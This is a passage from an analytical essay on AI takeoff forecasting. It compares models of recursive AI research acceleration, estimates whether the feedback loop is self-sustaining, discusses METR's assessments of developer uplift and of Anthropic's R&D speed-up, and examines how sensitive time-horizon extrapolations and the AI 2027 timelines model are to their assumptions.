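If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about 8 months if each took 70 per cent as long as the one before, 12 months at 89 per cent and 22 months at 120 per cent. On Davidson and Houlden's scale, these ratios correspond to r′ values of about 2.1, 1.2 and 0.8. All three lie within their range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the models differ more in their typical value of r′ than in their mathematics.

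Davidson and Houlden infer their estimate from how much efficiency rose as the number of researchers grew, and convert gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit. It estimates how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has moved from weak to strong human performance on various measures. Both methods extend a trend among humans to AI better than any human, for which no data exist.

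The models also start from different milestones. *AI 2027* estimated that a superhuman coder would make software research 5 times as fast, and that a superhuman researcher would make it 417 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's automated workforce is closer to the coder, because its researchers are no better than the people they replace. A simulation that started from the superhuman researcher would show a much faster takeoff, but it would leave out the acceleration that had already happened.

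The AI Futures Project lets compute grow during takeoff. This is why 43 per cent of Lifland's simulations reach superintelligence within three years, even though better taste alone accelerates research in only 38 per cent. Growing compute also makes very slow takeoffs less likely. Davidson expects that it would make the later part of his simulated explosion two to three times as fast. He thinks it would add much less to the explosion's total size, because software progress soon slows anyway once r′ is below 1.

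## Whether the feedback loop sustains itself today

Takeoff forecasts disagree partly because it is hard to tell how much AI already speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this effect and compared it with the strength needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

They rearrange the condition from their basic model into a product of three quantities:

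returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency > 1.

Research effort combines human researchers, experimental compute and AI researchers running on inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it has tripled each year, like staff numbers and the stock of chips. Efficiency has also tripled each year, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives returns of 1. The last quantity is the slope of 6.5 points given earlier. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

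Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15 per cent, progress would keep accelerating even without more staff or chips.

There is almost no direct evidence on the actual productivity gain, so Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In April 2026, staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three quantities is then 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to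 rise about 12-fold over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. The figure also describes a different model from the one the 16 points come from.

### How easily the answer changes

Using other published estimates of the returns to research changes the threshold substantially. The variants below follow from the formula in Cunningham and colleagues' paper but are not in the paper.

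| Estimate of returns to research | Returns | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop if the gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 19% | 0.47 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Erdil and colleagues, image recognition | 1.44 | 11% | 0.81 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 8% | 1.06 |

Under the estimate for language models, the reported uplift would be just enough to sustain the loop. But that estimate leaves out compute, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and compute was only about 0.96. The slope of 6.5 is uncertain too, and if it were 5, the threshold in the second row would rise to 20 per cent.

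The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain from AI had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 17 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A different correction lowers the estimated strength of the loop instead. Making staff four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, four times the labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. The strength of the loop then falls to 0.19.

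### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

Using the same model, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.8 times in Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation. Lower returns to research cannot explain most of the difference, since even the chess estimate raises the 1.8 only to 2.1. The gain per point must therefore be much smaller in Naam's version.

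Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain. Older data on the tradeoff between training and inference suggest that making a model one ECI point better is worth about as much as running it on 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. With a share of 10 per cent, one point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The strength of the loop is then 0.10 to 0.20, so it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This matches Naam's range, but other inputs could too, including the weaker effect of labour calculated above.

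By this method, the loop could sustain itself only if inference took up at least half of research spending. At the lower end of the tradeoff, it would fall just short even if inference took up all of it. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start of the year. An estimate of the gap that relies on this share could soon be out of date. The method also treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. If Tadepalli is right to reject that assumption, the gain per point is larger.

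Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* sums up Naam's other arguments: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. In September, Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagree with him on that point, but they find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

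In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun that fits this view. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. An agent's early improvements cost less, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. That result comes from a single run, and Naam's chart for a billion agents extends curves from far smaller experiments. Both concern using more copies of a given model and provide little evidence about what a better model would add.

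### How much faster people work

The uplift figures in these calculations are mostly people's own estimates, and a controlled experiment gave reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each one. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

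In a later study, published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time developers took to finish tasks by 18 per cent for those who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, and that the effect could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Neither study measured AI research, and both used much weaker tools than those of late 2026.

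METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Respondents reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. With these figures in place of Anthropic's fourfold estimate, the calibration would give a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

Anthropic staff report much higher gains, and their estimates are rising. In informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A 12-fold gain would meet the threshold for a model 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer model is almost certainly more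 than 16 points above it and would need a larger gain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

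### Code, tasks and progress

AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research, and it can do many research tasks without the models improving much faster. Anthropic's figures for these quantities differ widely:

| What Anthropic or METR measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More code need not mean better research |
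| Research decisions on which AI beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% in August 2026, against 1% five months earlier | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025 | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

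The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and covers work that AI does with only high-level supervision. If AI did this work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR much the same, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

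OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But people had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The number of completed tasks therefore reflects a good deal of human work.

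In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. Still, the results suggest that the agents were better at engineering than at deciding which experiments to run or what the experiments showed.

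### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

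The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

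METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Infobae also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since then, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

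Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower than METR's. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders who track only public models would see less acceleration.

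In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

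Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

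### What a doubled pace implies

Even if METR is right, progress can double in pace without being able to keep accelerating on its own. Staff and compute grew throughout the year, and AI's help came on top of that growth.

Combining the calibration with the Jones law shows how large this effect could be. If staff and experimental compute keep tripling each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and AI begins to add 9 per cent to research effort with each ECI point, the feedback loop has a strength of 0.56. It would therefore fade if the other inputs stopped growing. But while they grow, the ECI speeds up until it rises about 2.3 times as fast as before, then stays at that pace.

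How quickly it speeds up depends on λ, the duplication parameter. The table gives the index's average pace over the first year as a multiple of its old pace. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

| Gain in research effort per ECI point | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (too weak to sustain itself) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 15% (at the threshold) | 1.4 | 2.6 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is above both figures for the weaker loop. Counting only the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, it would still be about 1.7. Taken at face value, this suggests that each point now adds more than 9 per cent. But the estimate of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with a loop on either side of the threshold, and Anthropic's staff or experimental compute may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. If the pace kept rising while those inputs grew more slowly,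 that would be a clearer sign of self-sustaining acceleration.

### The case that the loop is strengthening quickly

Chan and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, think that AI could overcome both diminishing returns and the limits set by tasks that are hard to automate. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and copies of an AI that could do their jobs might add the equivalent of millions more. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

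This argument is mostly about what would follow full automation, so it is compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself today. It conflicts with Naam's view that diminishing returns would remain a serious obstacle even if AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues can argue that an average over the past two years could be misleading when a share of work rises from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. But the share cannot keep rising that fast for long, and the last tasks may be the hardest.

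Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he called for a slowdown. If he means that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, nearly all the evidence supports him. But Anthropic's published figures do not show whether the loop has passed the threshold for sustaining itself.

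The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to progress as mathematics has, where models went within a few years from unreliable arithmetic to a reported solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. He argues that in both fields, great persistence can turn up many results that people have missed. The comparison is weaker for AI research that needs large experiments, because these take much more compute than checking a finished proof.

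Recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Because the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's estimate implies that Anthropic was already about halfway to a tripling in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

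METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the loop will keep getting stronger.

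## How far the projections can be trusted

A projection of AI progress can go wrong in three ways. Its parameters, such as a doubling time, may be inaccurate. Its equation may have the wrong form. Or the process behind the data may change, as happened with world population growth when birth rates fell. Published error margins usually cover only errors in the parameters.

### One trend, three doubling times

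Forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the horizon's doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023 and 196 days for those since 2019. METR later measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Reaching a working month (about 167 hours) from there would take about 3.8 more doublings, and reaching a working year (about 2,000 hours) would take about 7.4.

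| Models in the fit | Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

Changing the starting year moves the one-month date by 13 months and the one-year date by more than two years. METR's confidence interval for the middle row is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month horizon between March and October 2027. That seven-month range is about half the 13-month spread from changing the starting year.

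A short window picks up a recent change sooner, but it contains few models, and each measurement is noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, yet METR's confidence intervals for the two overlap substantially. The trend is visible over several years but not over a few months.

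Fitting a trend to a long window assumes that the same process was at work throughout. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer grow from a low base. If that is right, the 89-day figure applies only to a temporary phase. METR's assessment of Anthropic found faster progress from October 2025 onwards, so there is little sign of the slowdown yet. But a statistical fit can't show whether the phase will last, because that depends on what companies do next.

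The estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, though the models had not changed. METR considers the new set better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

### Why recent horizons are unstable

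METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explains why the newest models are the hardest to measure. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. Coverage was thin even for the leading models of 2025, whose time horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range.

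METR's fitted curve has two adjustable numbers for each model, the horizon and the slope. Weaker models have plenty of tasks on both sides of the horizon, but Opus 4.6 has few beyond it, so its results on short tasks strongly influence the whole curve. The fitting method penalises confident mistakes heavily, so if the curve predicts 99.9 per cent success on easy tasks and the model manages 90 per cent, the best fit becomes much flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length and 80 per cent at a shorter one.

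METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The table compares the effect with that of other changes.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
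| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these problems, and Opus 4.6 is good at such problems in general. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

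The noise correction addresses errors in the human times. About 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. To correct for this, METR added noise, recorded how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is very rough, and METR can't rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

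Most of these alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of 2 in each direction. An error of a factor of 2 in the starting horizon moves every projected date by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months in the first table. An error in the doubling time shifts dates more the further ahead the projection goes. Most of the corrections lower the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', so they also lengthen the doubling time. In March, METR fixed a mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The doubling times in the first table predate that fix and are probably a little too short.

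METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, upholds that paper's core results but says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### A curve with a fixed date for infinity

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 shows how much the shape of the equation matters. It gave 45 per cent of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With the central settings, the horizon for 80 per cent success starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. If t is the number of months since the start, adding up the doublings gives

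horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent p of 1.15, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. In general, the time this takes is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, here 4.5/0.1. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time instead of 10, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15 per cent, after 30 months.

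A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The physicist objected that the simulations varied many inputs but held the 10 per cent fixed, though it was one of the most influential inputs and had little justification. The physicist also objected that the date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

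Running the model backwards also implied that research in 2022 went 0.6 times as fast with AI as without it, but AI tools can hardly have slowed research that much. The error came from how the code filled in AI's effect on research speed between two fixed points, a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors, 3.06. Eli Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of the gains over 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5. That gives a gain of 0.87, and so a factor of 1.87.

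In their reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters reported that correcting this error alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent.

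They kept the accelerating curve, however, and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines a task's length by how long people take. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially as that compute increases. They also argue that long tasks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage one kind of year-long project should soon manage others.

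They answer the objection about the starting horizon by saying that the doubling time depends on the level of capability. An AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would be much earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

That answer is reasonable, and the argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually. But it doesn't show when acceleration starts or why it should be a steady 10 per cent. Lifland guessed that acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings, he found that the curve accelerated too early. He had not found a better curve that was equally simple, so the next model kept the same form, with each doubling by default taking 8 per cent less effective compute than the one before.

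### Curves that look alike at first

The next table compares this curve with two others that start at the same level. The exponential doubles every 4.5 months throughout. The S-curve starts at nearly the same growth rate but levels off at 50 times the starting level. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Months | S-curve | Exponential | *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
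| 9 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 12 | 16 | 29 |
| 27 | 28 | 64 | 420 |
| 36 | 42 | 256 | 40,000 |
| 45 | 48 | 1,024 | infinite |

After 18 months, the S-curve and the accelerating curve are both still within a factor of 2 of the exponential, roughly the error margin on a single METR measurement. After 36 months, they differ from each other by a factor of almost 1,000.

Using real data, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to 11 of METR's measurements. The difference in fit was negligible, but one curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. A later post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the same general point.

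METR is more confident about the shape of the trend. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is evidence against strong acceleration over that period, but the fit could easily have missed a milder or later acceleration. Ord's warning that local measurements cannot settle the long-run shape also applies here.

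METR also rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing. Until growth slows, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling, and small changes in the data produce very different estimates of it. The second method in the *AI 2027* forecast had this problem because it used an S-curve for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0, well above the 1.5 they expected from the best human. A ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it already.

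### The record so far

*AI 2027* made specific predictions, which two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded in early 2026. They found that quantitative measures had progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best result was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

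The 65 per cent depends on how they averaged the results. Averaging within each category first gives 58 to 66 per cent. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 and a median of 84 per cent, partly because seven concerned compute, which grew mostly as expected. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the group had circulated, which contained an error.

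In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate of progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, or about 75 per cent. Some of the rise may come from their dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

Other forecasters have overestimated some results and underestimated others. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about 2. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI sees little reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much in response to having overestimated some results.

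By contrast, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR forecaster wrote that predictions about software made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

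One wrong parameter can make a forecast inaccurate even if several others are good. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quotes Scott Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which used trends in compute to estimate when AI would match the brain. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed, based mainly on one image-recognition task, that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, improvement at 30 per cent a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while improvement at 200 per cent multiplies it by 243.

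### Why forecasts still differ by decades

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median arrival dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100.

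Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Institute's panel was asked about AI that surpasses 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, which covers far more than AI research. Even within software, the forecast depends heavily on the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects a 90 per cent horizon of hours or days on the same kind of task.

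Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025, but it adds that the two need not go together. Someone may expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is a long way off, because they doubt that the scores are a good guide to performance in real work. A correct benchmark forecast would give them no reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

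### What a simulated frequency means

When 70 per cent of simulated histories reach a milestone by 2030, the milestone has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by then, assuming the equations are right and the input ranges are well chosen. Running more simulations makes the percentage more precise but does not make either assumption more likely to be true. The *AI 2027* model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell by about 25 percentage points after corrections to the model, and the original estimate of 55 per cent did not account for the possibility of such errors. Tadepalli's estimate of a 49 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion should be read with the same caution.

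One way to allow for a faulty model is a weighted average:

probability = w × f + (1 − w) × q.

In the August update, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80. He would have reached about the same figures by assuming an 80 per cent chance that the model is right and, if it is wrong, a 20 per cent chance of an automated coder by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2035. Halstead did not calculate them this way, but the example shows that a ten-point reduction can reflect a 20 per cent chance that the model is wrong.

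Lifland made a similar adjustment to the older model. Its median was December 2028, and his own was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. He still adjusts the new model for unknown mistakes, but by less, because the group has tested it more thoroughly.

### When a simple extrapolation is enough

The AI Futures Project's own work suggests that extra equations may add little to a forecast when the predicted date is fairly close. Lifland and colleagues report that their three-input extrapolation of coding uplift gives similar dates to the full model. A reader can check this simpler calculation in a minute, whereas the error in the *AI 2027* code was found only because an outsider examined the model in detail.

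A simple curve is also less likely to fit noise when there is little data. The simpler version of the superhuman-coder forecast had at least nine parameters, and titotal argues that 11 measurements are too few to estimate that many. Forecasters have to choose most of the values by judgement, so the result can reflect what they already believed. An exponential with a wide error margin is probably the better forecast for the next few doublings of the time horizon, if compute, staff and training methods keep changing at about their recent pace.

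A structural model, which represents those inputs separately, is more useful when one of them is about to change. A forecaster cannot work out from a straight line on METR's chart what would happen if growth in compute halved, but can use the latest AI Futures model to estimate, for example, how policies that restrict compute would affect progress. The model's main forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies decide to slow down, the forecast dates no longer apply, even if every equation in the model is correct.
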